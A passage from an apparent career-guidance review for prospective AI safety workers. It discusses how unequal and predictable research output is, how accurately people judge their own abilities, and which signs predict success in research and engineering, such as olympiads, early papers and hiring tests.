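Estimates of Q from the first few years of a career predicted Nobel prizes better than total citations did, while the number of papers was barely better than chance. But the predictions were often badly wrong. When Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers, about 40% of those who went on to write more than 70 ended up more than two standard deviations from their predicted score on a common citation measure. The figure would have been nearer 5% if the model's margins of error had been right. The method also uses the citations a paper has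 received after ten years, so an estimate based on the first six years of someone's work isn't ready until year 16, which is too late for any AI safety employer.

### Is the personal factor talent?

Researchers disagree about what Q represents. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin objects to interpreting it as talent. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he notes that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, and argues that an updated model of random copying could produce scientists with several highly cited papers even if all scientists were equally talented. Q may also change during a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu et al., 2017) models periods when a person's best work clusters together.

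Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the Q-model on people who write free software, whose work is more like a research engineer's than a physicist's is. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 careers and measured each project's impact by how many other software packages came to rely on it. They reasoned that a lasting personal advantage should make even a person's earliest and latest projects similar in impact, whereas if success only brings more success for a while, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. They found that about a fifth of the similarity lasted and the rest faded. The true lasting share may be higher, because most projects had no measurable impact and including them lowers the estimate.

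Ibrahim and Zaki call even the lasting part "positional advantage", because it could reflect someone's visibility or connections as well as skill. The model would fit equally well if Q depended on education or employer. This matters to someone choosing a job because, as Daniel and Todd point out, if results depend mainly on a person's surroundings, the best way to achieve more is to change them. A researcher with mediocre results at a badly run organisation may just need a better mentor or more computing power.

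AI tools could narrow the differences between people by helping the weaker ones most, or widen them by multiplying what the strongest can do. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same programmers before and after the release of ChatGPT and detected no change in the weight of the lasting factor. Their estimate was +0.03, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to +0.23, so a sizeable change in either direction remains possible. Their data also end in September 2025.

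### From past results to predictions

All the top-1% shares above describe performance as measured afterwards (ex post). Someone choosing a career needs to know what performance people could have predicted beforehand (ex ante).

Lotteries show how far apart the two can be. A few people win nearly all the money, yet every ticket had the same chance. Someone who buys ten tickets can expect to win ten times as much as someone who buys one, so ticket purchases do predict winnings. But expected winnings are only as unequal as the purchases, however large the jackpot is. The same applies if output is ability multiplied by luck and the two are unrelated:

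expected output, given ability = ability × average luck

Heavy-tailed luck can therefore make past results very unequal without making anyone's future results much more predictable.

This matters for a claim Todd makes in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, which summarises the review for people planning careers. He suggests that in fields where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, such as scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher.

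To test this, suppose that researchers' output is log-normal and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% would then produce about 9% of the total, slightly more than their share of citations in science. The 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median and the 95th is 1.64 above it, so a researcher at the 95th percentile would produce e^(1.64 − 0.84), or about 2.2, times as much as one at the 80th.

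That calculation assumes that people know how much they will achieve, but in practice they have only a forecast. Structured interviews have a correlation of about 0.4 with performance in ordinary jobs. If the forecast has the same correlation with the logarithm of output, a forecast one standard deviation higher predicts a result only 0.4 standard deviations higher, which multiplies expected output by e^(0.4 × 0.80), or about 1.4. The next table gives the fit that people at different percentiles should expect, where 1 is the average for the group.

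| Percentile | Fit, if this is the person's true position | Expected fit, if this is only a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 80th | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 95th | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 99th | 6.2 | 2.3 |

A forecast this weak often ranks people in the wrong order. If one person's forecast is at the 80th percentile and another's is at the 95th, the person with the lower forecast will do better about 40% of the time.

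Such a forecast would imply a threefold difference between the 80th and 95th percentiles only if output were so unequal that the top 1% produced about 86% of it. Output is nearly that unequal among start-ups, but not in scientific research. Todd's "several times" is therefore too strong for most people considering research, although a 40% gain in expected output is still a good reason to prefer one job over another of similar importance.

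Some forecasts are better than this. The evidence that differences in achievement can be predicted is clearest in science, where earlier citations and, in mathematics, olympiad scores are useful predictors. Experts can also sometimes judge projects well. Of the inventions that a Canadian advice programme rated highest, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those it rated lowest.

Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predictable performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work such as research or running an organisation. They say this guess is based more on their general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, and that the review made them slightly less confident in it. They argue that people who are unsure should still act partly as if it were true, because someone who sees a 50% chance of huge differences and a 50% chance of small ones should expect fairly large differences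 on average.

### What should someone in AI safety conclude?

None of these figures come from AI safety, and nobody seems to have a good measurement of how much people's output varies there. Citations would be a poor substitute, because a widely cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer, and an engineer who fixes a dangerous flaw inside a company may never publish the work. Daniel and Todd mention the field only in a list of open questions, where they ask whether people in parts of it need a minimum level of ability to achieve anything.

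Without direct evidence, people can use the general pattern to support quite different career advice. One possible lesson is that newcomers should try research because they might turn out to be exceptional. Suppose a median researcher does one unit of good a year, and Owen, who has no idea how good he would be at research, could do two units a year in operations. If research output is as unequal as in the last table, the average researcher does 1.65 units a year, so Owen should expect to do less good in research. But suppose a year of research would show him exactly how productive he was. He could then stay if he could do more than two units a year, which has a 24% chance, and otherwise take the operations job. Over ten years he could expect to do about 24.5 units of good this way, compared with 20 if he went straight into operations.

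The benefit comes almost entirely from what he learns in the first year. If that year gave him a forecast with a correlation of only 0.4, he could expect about 21 units, barely more than in operations. The case for trying research is therefore much stronger for someone who can find a demanding project and honest feedback. The case also depends on the operations job still being available a year later.

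The same inequality can seem to support the opposite advice, that people should leave research unless they are near the top. In a heavy-tailed field, most people produce less than the average. In the example above, 69% of researchers do, and the median researcher produces 61% of the average. If research below some threshold is also useless, many below-average researchers would do more good elsewhere.

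But few people can know early in their careers that they belong to that majority. Someone with a middling forecast of the kind in the table should expect a fit of 0.9, which is a weak reason to leave a field. The advice also assumes that ordinary research has little value. That may be true for new theories of how AI systems form goals, if everyone ends up using only the best one. It is less likely for testing whether a safety method works on 20 different models, because a competent researcher can do a useful part of that work. Leaving makes more sense for someone who has several years of results, good support and a strong alternative.

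Another possibility is to help strong researchers produce more. If a manager makes six average researchers 20% more productive, the team gains as much output as 1.2 extra average researchers would produce (6 × 0.2). By this measure, someone who would be an average researcher does more good as that manager, even without producing any research of their own. To match the research they would otherwise produce, an average researcher would have to raise the team's output by 17%, and someone twice as productive would have to raise it by 33%.

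How much a manager adds depends on whom they support. If the six researchers are each twice as productive as average, a 20% improvement is worth 2.4 average researchers. A heavy tail therefore makes good management more valuable, provided that managers can get jobs with the strongest teams. Managers may be able to identify those teams more easily than newcomers can predict their own talent, because the researchers already have track records. The number of people matters too. Making 20 researchers each 6% more productive also adds 1.2 researchers' worth of output, and a manager might support that many by meeting each of them for half an hour a week.

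These figures leave out replaceability. If the next candidate for the management job would have made the six researchers 15% more productive, choosing the better manager adds only 0.3 of a researcher. If the team would otherwise have had no manager, hiring this one adds the full 1.2. The 20% productivity gain is also an assumption. A research manager who wants to check it could ask the researchers which delays or abandoned projects they would have had without help, and roughly how many weeks they would have lost to each.

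## How accurately do people judge their own abilities?

Managers can look up a researcher's track record, but newcomers often have little to go on except their own opinion of what they are good at, which is a weak guide. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgements. The correlations averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as reading faces, to 0.63 for command of a language. Skills at work averaged 0.26, well below the 0.42 for structured interviews.

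Studies of intelligence give almost the same figure. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) pooled 93 studies of 36,833 adults and found a correlation of 0.30 between how intelligent people think they are and how they score on intelligence tests. An earlier version of the analysis, Patzl's *You (don't) know best what you can do* (2021), found 0.31 across 98 studies and 54,566 people. The positive correlation hardly depends on the method, since it was clear in 96% of nearly 5,000 ways of selecting and analysing the 2024 data.

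### What a correlation of 0.29 means

Suppose a thousand people rate their own ability, and both their ratings and their true abilities follow bell curves. The next table shows what to expect of the hundred who rate themselves highest.

| Correlation | Where it applies | Share who belong in the top tenth | Share who are below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure chance | 10% | 50% |
| 0.20 | Self-ratings on complex tasks | 17% | 36% |
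| 0.29 | Self-ratings on average | 21% | 30% |
| 0.40 | Roughly, structured interviews | 27% | 23% |
| 0.63 | Self-ratings of language skill | 41% | 9% |

If self-rated and actual ability correlate at 0.29, about one in five of the most confident tenth of people are also in the top tenth for ability, and nearly a third are below average in ability. Likewise, 30% of the people in the top tenth for ability give themselves a below-average rating. Anyone who rules out a career because they feel mediocre could easily be one of them.

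A person can correct for this by moving their self-rating towards the average, as with estimates of a role's importance. If self-ratings and ability have a correlation of 0.29, someone whose self-rating is higher than 90% of other people's should guess they are at about the 64th percentile of ability, and someone whose self-rating is higher than only 10% should guess the 36th.

These figures depend on how a self-rating compares with other people's self-ratings. If most people overrate themselves, placing yourself in the top third may be typical, and your best guess would then be that you are average.

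### When people judge themselves better

People tend to judge their specific skills more accurately than their broad abilities. In Zell and Krizan's synthesis, self-ratings of a particular skill had an average correlation of 0.28 with performance, compared with 0.18 for self-ratings of a broad ability. A basketball player can check his free-throw record, but he can define "athleticism" as whatever he happens to do well. Someone considering safety research will therefore probably learn more by asking "Could I reproduce this paper's main experiment in two weeks?" than by asking "Would I be a good researcher?"

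The correlation between self-ratings and performance also varied with the task. It was 0.30 where performance had an objective score and 0.22 where someone judged it. It was 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, and 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the figures for familiarity and complexity each come from only two meta-analyses and Zell and Krizan did no significance tests. Performance on complex tasks is also harder to measure, which would lower the correlation even if people judged their abilities equally well.

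Feedback probably explains much of the pattern. People speaking a foreign language soon find out whether others understand them, but people rarely learn whether someone they suspected of lying really was. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that people judge their numerical ability more accurately than their verbal or spatial ability, perhaps because they can see how well they do at everyday tasks like splitting a restaurant bill.

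Taking a test doesn't seem to make people much better at judging their ability. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.27 when people rated themselves before the test and 0.29 when they did so afterwards. Testing may make people more modest, though. According to *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students*, people who had just taken an intelligence test rated themselves five IQ points lower than people who hadn't taken it yet. If everyone's rating dropped by five points, the ratings would be less inflated but would rank people no more accurately.

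By these standards, a research engineer should find it easier than a theorist to judge their own ability. Code runs or crashes within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a theory of how AI systems form goals was worth pursuing.

### Are the least able also the least aware?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, asked 65 Cornell students to rate 30 jokes, then scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student also estimated how their ability to recognise what's funny compared with the average Cornell student's. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. The top quarter slightly underestimated themselves. Tests of logic and grammar gave similar results, and the pattern became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

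Kruger and Dunning argue that people often need the same skill to do something well and to notice that they have done it badly. For example, a writer who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't see that he has broken it. In support of this, they found that training low scorers in logic helped them recognise how poor their earlier answers had been.

In "Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), students who rated themselves higher at judging jokes tended to be better at it, with a correlation of 0.39, so feeling unsure of yourself is not a sign of hidden talent. The study is popularly misreported as finding that incompetent people think they are better than experts.

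Critics think that much of the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If students had no insight into their own ability and all guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 23. This would look like a Dunning-Kruger effect even though the weak students knew no less about themselves than the strong ones.

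Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would produce equally large errors at the top and bottom, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were much larger. But the imaginary students' errors are also larger at the bottom, because their general tendency to overrate themselves adds to the error there and cancels some of it at the top. Real data can come close to this extreme case. In results described by Fortune (2023), the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of the other students, and the highest scorers 68%.

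Bad luck on a test can also make people look overconfident. An average student with a headache may score in the bottom quarter, and her accurate belief that she is average will then look like overconfidence. Dunning disputed this sort of explanation in The Psychologist, after the psychologists Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala argued that researchers shouldn't use the same test both to sort people into groups and to check their self-ratings.

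Researchers using newer methods check whether weak performers' self-ratings are more scattered or track performance less closely, rather than comparing quarters. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) used both old and new methods in two studies, in which 425 and 317 people thought of creative uses for objects such as a brick. Comparing quarters always produced the effect, but the newer methods didn't do so consistently.

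Other researchers have argued over a similar result for intelligence. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted people's self-ratings to a different scale. Gignac and Zajenkowski redid the analysis with his preferred conversion in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* and again found no support for the effect. Clearer Thinking, which tested 1,817 Americans, concluded that the pattern can usually be reproduced by assuming that people guess too close to the average and somewhat too high.

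Some evidence also suggests that the original explanation is partly right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the 1999 studies with about 4,000 people. Their model fitted the results better when they assumed that low performers were worse at telling whether they had answered correctly. Regression and self-flattery probably produce most of the familiar graph, with a real difference in insight contributing in some tasks.

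Kruger and Dunning and their critics agree that low scorers tend to overestimate themselves. Showing people their results should correct most of the error if the critics are right, but if Kruger and Dunning are right, some people will also need training before they can understand what was wrong with their work.

People in highly selected groups can still misjudge their abilities. The University of São Paulo accepts 5–10% of applicants for its training in general surgery. When researchers there scored trainees on keyhole gallbladder operations, the best and worst quarters had rated themselves about equally, according to *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. This study also compared quarters, so it can't settle the dispute, but it does show that trainees' confidence was a poor guide to how well they operated.

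### Why people underrate themselves at hard tasks

People overrate themselves on some abilities but not others. In *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999), Kruger asked 37 students to compare themselves with their classmates on eight abilities. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022), Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman asked 240 American online workers the same questions. If people judged themselves accurately, the average answer in each row below would be about 50.

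| Ability | Average percentile, students | Average percentile, online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |

Korbmacher and colleagues also asked about easier and harder versions of the same abilities. On average, people asked about driving an automatic car in their own country put themselves at the 66th percentile, while those asked about driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, put themselves at the 41st.

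Kruger's explanation is that people think about their own skill and neglect everyone else's. Someone who can't juggle concludes that they are worse than average, forgetting that hardly anyone else can juggle either.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish overestimation, which is thinking you did better than you did, from overplacement, which is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly think they did worse than others. Moore and Healy showed that even a perfectly logical person could make these mistakes.

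Suppose Lena takes a ten-question quiz on which she expected everyone to score about 5. The quiz is very hard, and both she and the others score 2. Her gut feeling is that she got 2, but she knows that gut feelings are unreliable, so she settles on a figure between 2 and 5. She has even less information about the others, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5. In Moore and Healy's model, these estimates depend on how much quizzes vary in difficulty (D), how much people vary in ability (A) and how unreliable gut feelings are (E), all measured as variances:

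estimate of own score = 5 + (D + A) ÷ (D + A + E) × (gut feeling − 5)

estimate of others' score = 5 + D ÷ (D + A + E) × (gut feeling − 5)

If all three variances are equal, Lena estimates 3 for herself and 4 for the others. She overestimates her own score but still wrongly believes she did worse than everyone else. If the quiz had been easy and everyone had scored 8, she would have estimated 7 for herself and 6 for the others.

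People can greatly underestimate how they compare with others on difficult tasks. Moore and Healy mention a contest about the native plants of the Amazon in which the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. This underestimation can also keep people out of competitions. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes an experiment in which too few people entered a market that looked difficult.

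Work in AI safety looks difficult to most newcomers, so some of them probably underrate themselves in the same way. They see their own confusion, abandoned drafts and broken code, but only the finished work of other people. Nobody has tested this on AI safety applicants, who may be more confident than the people in these experiments, since those who underrate themselves most may never apply.

Comparing yourself with famous researchers makes your self-assessment even less accurate, because few of the other likely applicants for a job are famous. In the earlier example of unequal research output, someone at the 80th percentile has a good fit (1.4) but produces only about a tenth as much as someone at the 99.9th percentile. A newcomer who looks only at that gap could turn down a job that suits them well.

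To judge their abilities more accurately, people need information about the right comparison group. Just asking them to compare themselves with others doesn't clearly help. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that answers to questions worded this way predicted intelligence no better once other differences between studies were taken into account. It would be more useful to read the work that successful applicants submitted, or to ask several of them how long it took and how often they got stuck.

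### When do colleagues judge better?

An experienced colleague often already knows how other people perform. A mentor who has supervised 30 newcomers knows what a normal first draft looks like, while each newcomer has seen only their own being written. People also notice biases in others that they miss in themselves, according to research cited by Zell and Krizan.

But colleagues aren't always good judges. Stereotypes can influence supervisors, and many people give praise out of politeness, which the recipient tends to take literally. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, students who did badly on the test were also worse at grading other people's answers, so encouragement from a fellow beginner is poor evidence of ability.

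Even experts disagree when quality is a matter of taste. One of the eight comedians who rated the jokes agreed so little with the other seven that Kruger and Dunning excluded that comedian's ratings. The quality of research is also hard to judge. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) compared machine learning researchers' rankings of their own papers with reviewers' decisions. When a researcher had one paper accepted and another rejected, they had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The reviewers may have been wrong in some cases, and co-authors often disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

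Asking several people should therefore help. If three colleagues' opinions each correlate at only 0.29 with someone's ability, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the three correlates at 0.46. The gain is smaller if the colleagues have all seen the same presentation or talked to each other about it first.

People can judge some aspects of their own abilities and fit more easily than others can. For example, a colleague who admires a piece of code may not know that it took three weekends, that an AI model wrote most of it, or whether the person who did the work would willingly do it again.

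### Judging skill now and forecasting it later

Most of this research compares self-ratings with performance at around the same time, and people make large mistakes even over such a short period. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), participants predicted their scores on a test. They were mildly overconfident on average, expecting 13.9 correct answers and getting 12.8, but some overestimated their score by as much as 16 points and others underestimated it by as much as 10. About 56% guessed too high and 34% too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.24.

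Someone choosing a career has to predict how good they will be after years of practice, and there is much less evidence on how accurate such predictions are. One meta-analysis in Zell and Krizan's synthesis, covering 32 studies that followed students over time, found an average correlation of 0.24 between students' beliefs about their academic ability and their achievement. Students with good grades tend both to rate their ability highly and to get good grades later, so this correlation doesn't show that students' beliefs improve on a prediction made from past grades. Zell and Krizan excluded meta-analyses that reported only results adjusted for factors such as past performance.

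Self-ratings can predict future skill less well than present skill. As a rough illustration, suppose self-ratings have a correlation of 0.29 with present skill, and present skill has a correlation of 0.5 with skill in five years. If people know nothing else about their future, their self-ratings now would have a correlation of 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.15, with their skill in five years. Only about 15% of the most confident tenth would then be in the top tenth for skill. People may do better than this if they know how fast they are learning or how hard they intend to work, though they can be wrong about those too.

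No published study seems to have compared how newcomers to AI safety rate their abilities with what they later achieve. Much of the work is complex and unfamiliar to them, and often its quality can be judged only by other people's opinions. People judge themselves least accurately under these conditions, so 0.20 may be a better guess than 0.29 for research. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how people judge themselves when working with AI, also warns that confidence can diverge from performance where independent feedback is weak.

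Fellowships could collect the missing evidence cheaply by asking each applicant to predict how they would rank among the others, asking mentors for their own predictions, and comparing both with the applicants' work three years later. They would need to follow rejected applicants too, or they would learn nothing about capable people whom the selection committee had turned away.

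## Which early signs predict who will do well in research or engineering?

Newcomers who can't reliably judge their own abilities can look at the signs employers use. Most research on how well those signs predict performance comes from ordinary jobs.

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 paper was the standard summary of this research until Paul Sackett and his colleagues revised it in 2022, lowering most of the correlations. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side.

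| Sign | Correlation with performance, 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end (about one setting in ten is lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

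(To use biographical data, an employer finds out which facts about earlier employees went with good performance, and scores applicants on those.)

The signs at the top of the table are specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that employers generally learn more by sampling someone's work, or asking what they did in a similar situation, than by measuring a general trait. But the table gives averages, and results vary widely between employers. For structured interviews, the correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a badly designed interview may be little better than an informal conversation.

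Combining signs improves prediction. By Sackett and colleagues' figures, the best weighted combination of six common methods correlates 0.61 with performance, compared with 0.42 for the best single method. Leaving out the cognitive test lowers the combination's correlation only to 0.56.

Job knowledge tests and work samples are less useful for judging beginners, who may expect to learn the necessary skills on the job. The studies also don't show whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones.

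Most people in these studies had enough experience to be plausible candidates. The figure of 0.07 for years of experience means only that additional years made little difference among them, not that a novice would do a job as well as a veteran.

### Why good predictors look weak among selected people

Suppose 1,000 people audition for a choir, and their sight-reading scores correlate at 0.5 with how well they would sing after a year. If the choir admits the 100 best sight-readers, the correlation among its members will be only about 0.23, because they all read music well and differ mainly in other ways. A conductor who studied only the members might wrongly conclude that sight-reading hardly matters.

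Statisticians call this range restriction. The correlation among the people selected is:

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those selected, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Selecting the top tenth of applicants makes u about 0.41.

Psychologists use the formula in reverse to estimate how well a test would work among applicants when they have data only on employees. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but think earlier reviewers misapplied it. In some studies, employers test applicants and later measure the performance of those they hired. In about 80% of studies, researchers test current employees. These employees were usually hired on other grounds, so their scores on the new test should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier reviewers nevertheless took u from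 the studies of applicants and applied it to all the others.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on the choice of u. If a test correlates at 0.25 with performance among current staff, the corrected figure is 0.40 when u is 0.6 and 0.26 when u is 0.95.

Critics reply that current employees' scores often vary less than those of the wider workforce, partly because weak staff leave or lose their jobs. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and his co-authors favour a correction whenever researchers have the information to make one. But many of the original studies don't say how the employer chose its staff.

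The dispute matters most for cognitive tests. Schmidt and Hunter estimated their correlation with job performance at 0.51, and Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31, while *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found 0.22 in data from this century. Critics think the newer figures are too low. Sackett and colleagues still regard cognitive tests as the best available predictor for jobs that begin with long, expensive training, although the evidence for this may need the same revision.

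Range restriction also affects research on scientists. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* analysed 39,337 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Only 17.4% were funded, and most of these had excellent review scores. Researchers who follow only funded projects might therefore find little connection between scores and results, even if reviewers judged the applications well.

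The same caution applies to claims about which skills matter in AI safety. A research lead who says that mathematical ability makes no difference on her team may have hired only good mathematicians. Selection can even reverse the relationship between two skills. If a fellowship admits people who are outstanding at either mathematics or programming, its better mathematicians may tend to be its worse programmers, even if the two skills go together among applicants.

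### Do mathematical olympiads predict research?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics.

Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations. Scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, and a competitor who scored that much higher than another could expect to write about a third more papers and receive about 60% more citations. Points on the harder problems were better predictors than points on the easier ones.

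The differences were greatest for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten top-ranked departments. That ratio is based on few people, since only about 0.2% of the competitors, or roughly ten, won a Fields Medal.

A high score may also cause some of the later success, by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Opportunities seem to matter too, since competitors from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than competitors from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't tell how much of this gap came from weaker universities, the need to earn money or different career preferences.

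*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) compared participants in five science olympiads with the winners of 126 major scientific prizes from 2010 to 2023. About one in 56 mathematics gold medallists had won one of these prizes, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. No biology olympiad participants had won one.

A gold medal is thus a strong sign of ability, but the lack of one is hardly a sign of anything. About 95% of the prizewinners had never taken part in any of the five olympiads. Learning that a person never took part should therefore lower the odds you give them of a major prize by only about 5%, or by about 13% for a prize in mathematics. (Older winners had fewer chances to compete, so the reduction should be somewhat larger for young people.)

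These results probably apply best to theoretical AI safety research that involves proofs. Even in that work, a researcher may spend a year on a question that turns out to have no useful answer, whereas olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours.

### Do early papers predict later ones?

In *Identification of young talented individuals in the natural and life sciences*, Bornmann and Haunschild (2022) studied scientists who published their first paper between 1999 and 2003. They compared two groups based on papers in highly cited journals during the scientists' first ten years: 57,677 who ranked in the top 1% of their field, and 77,215 who ranked between the top 5% and the top 10%.

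The top group's later papers were typically at the 68th percentile for citations, compared with the 59th for the other group. Early success predicted later success, but the groups overlapped a great deal. A quarter of the top group were below the 56th percentile, and a quarter of the others were above the 72nd. The number of early papers was a weaker sign, with a gap of less than five percentiles.

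Newcomers to AI safety have far less than ten years of publications, and predictions get worse with a shorter record. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, using the careers of 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. They tested a published model for predicting a scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The model used current h-index, number of papers, years since first publication, number of different journals and number of papers in leading journals.

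At first the model looked impressive. When Penner and colleagues pooled prominent scientists at all stages of their careers, it explained about 75% of the variation in their h-indexes 15 years later. But an h-index can never fall, so a large part of anyone's future score is simply the score they already have. Suppose everyone's h-index grows each year by a random amount that has nothing to do with ability. The share of the variation that today's score explains is then:

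years so far ÷ (years so far + years ahead)

After ten years, the current score would explain two-thirds of the variation in scores five years later, even though nobody could predict who would gain more in those five years. When Penner and colleagues predicted the increase in the h-index instead of the total, the model did much worse, especially for younger scientists. In *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), they tested the original model on 100 assistant professors of physics at leading American universities. Its predictions were weakest when based on only the first few years of a career, when employers would most like to have them.

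Penner and colleagues found some connection between the papers prominent scientists wrote in one five-year period and those they wrote in the next, but it was much weaker for the younger researchers. This agrees with Sinatra and colleagues' model of scientific careers, in which luck accounts for most of the difference in citations between papers.

### Does failing early make people better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 young scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups didn't differ noticeably in publications, citations or any other characteristic the researchers measured. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

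Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But narrowly missing out also raised a person's chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

If the people who gave up were the weaker ones, the remaining near misses would do better on average even if none of them had improved. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the winners with the poorest results until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better, and the team concluded that failure had probably improved some people's work.

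Their adjustment may not have been enough. Suppose 100 winners and 100 near misses are equally able as groups. Then 28 winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, and the 40 weakest near misses leave. Removing the 12 weakest remaining winners leaves 60 people in each group. But the remaining near misses are the top 60% of their original group, while the remaining winners include people who ranked much lower in theirs, so the near misses would do better even if rejection had taught them nothing.

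Later evidence supports this explanation. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries. The researchers found the same advantage among near misses who applied again, but it disappeared when they counted all applicants near the cut-off, including those who never reapplied. They suspect that rejected applicants whose work was already highly cited were more likely to try again.

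They also found that early winners got more grants later, largely because they applied more often rather than because reviewers favoured them. So a narrow rejection probably doesn't make someone a better researcher. It also isn't good evidence that they are a worse one, and it does most harm when it leads a capable person to stop applying.

Winning a first major grant doesn't guarantee later success. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who had won their first major grant from one NIH institute, and 43% of them failed to win another. Competition was intense, so some of those who failed may have been unlucky rather than weak.

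### What predicts good engineering?

Sackett and colleagues give no separate figure for coding tests, so the evidence for using them is indirect. They see no obvious reason why a job knowledge test should work better for accountants than for engineers. The general figures of 0.40 for knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples are therefore reasonable guesses for software jobs, if the test resembles the work.

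Many coding tests measure what psychologists call maximum performance, which is what someone can do when trying their hardest, rather than typical performance, which is what they do from week to week on the job. In the 1980s, the US Army measured something close to maximum performance by having trained observers watch soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio. Similarly, a one-hour programming puzzle may show that a candidate can write a clever algorithm under pressure, but not whether they will check an experiment's data carefully on a dull afternoon six months later.

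Puzzles also don't test some skills that AI safety employers told MATS they have trouble finding. Engineers need to find their way around a large program that other people wrote, coordinate changes with colleagues, and judge whether a piece of code has to last a week or several years. They increasingly need to supervise AI systems that write whole features. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when the AI's code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A better work sample might ask candidates to review AI-written code that runs correctly but would be hard to maintain. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a test predicts performance in AI safety.

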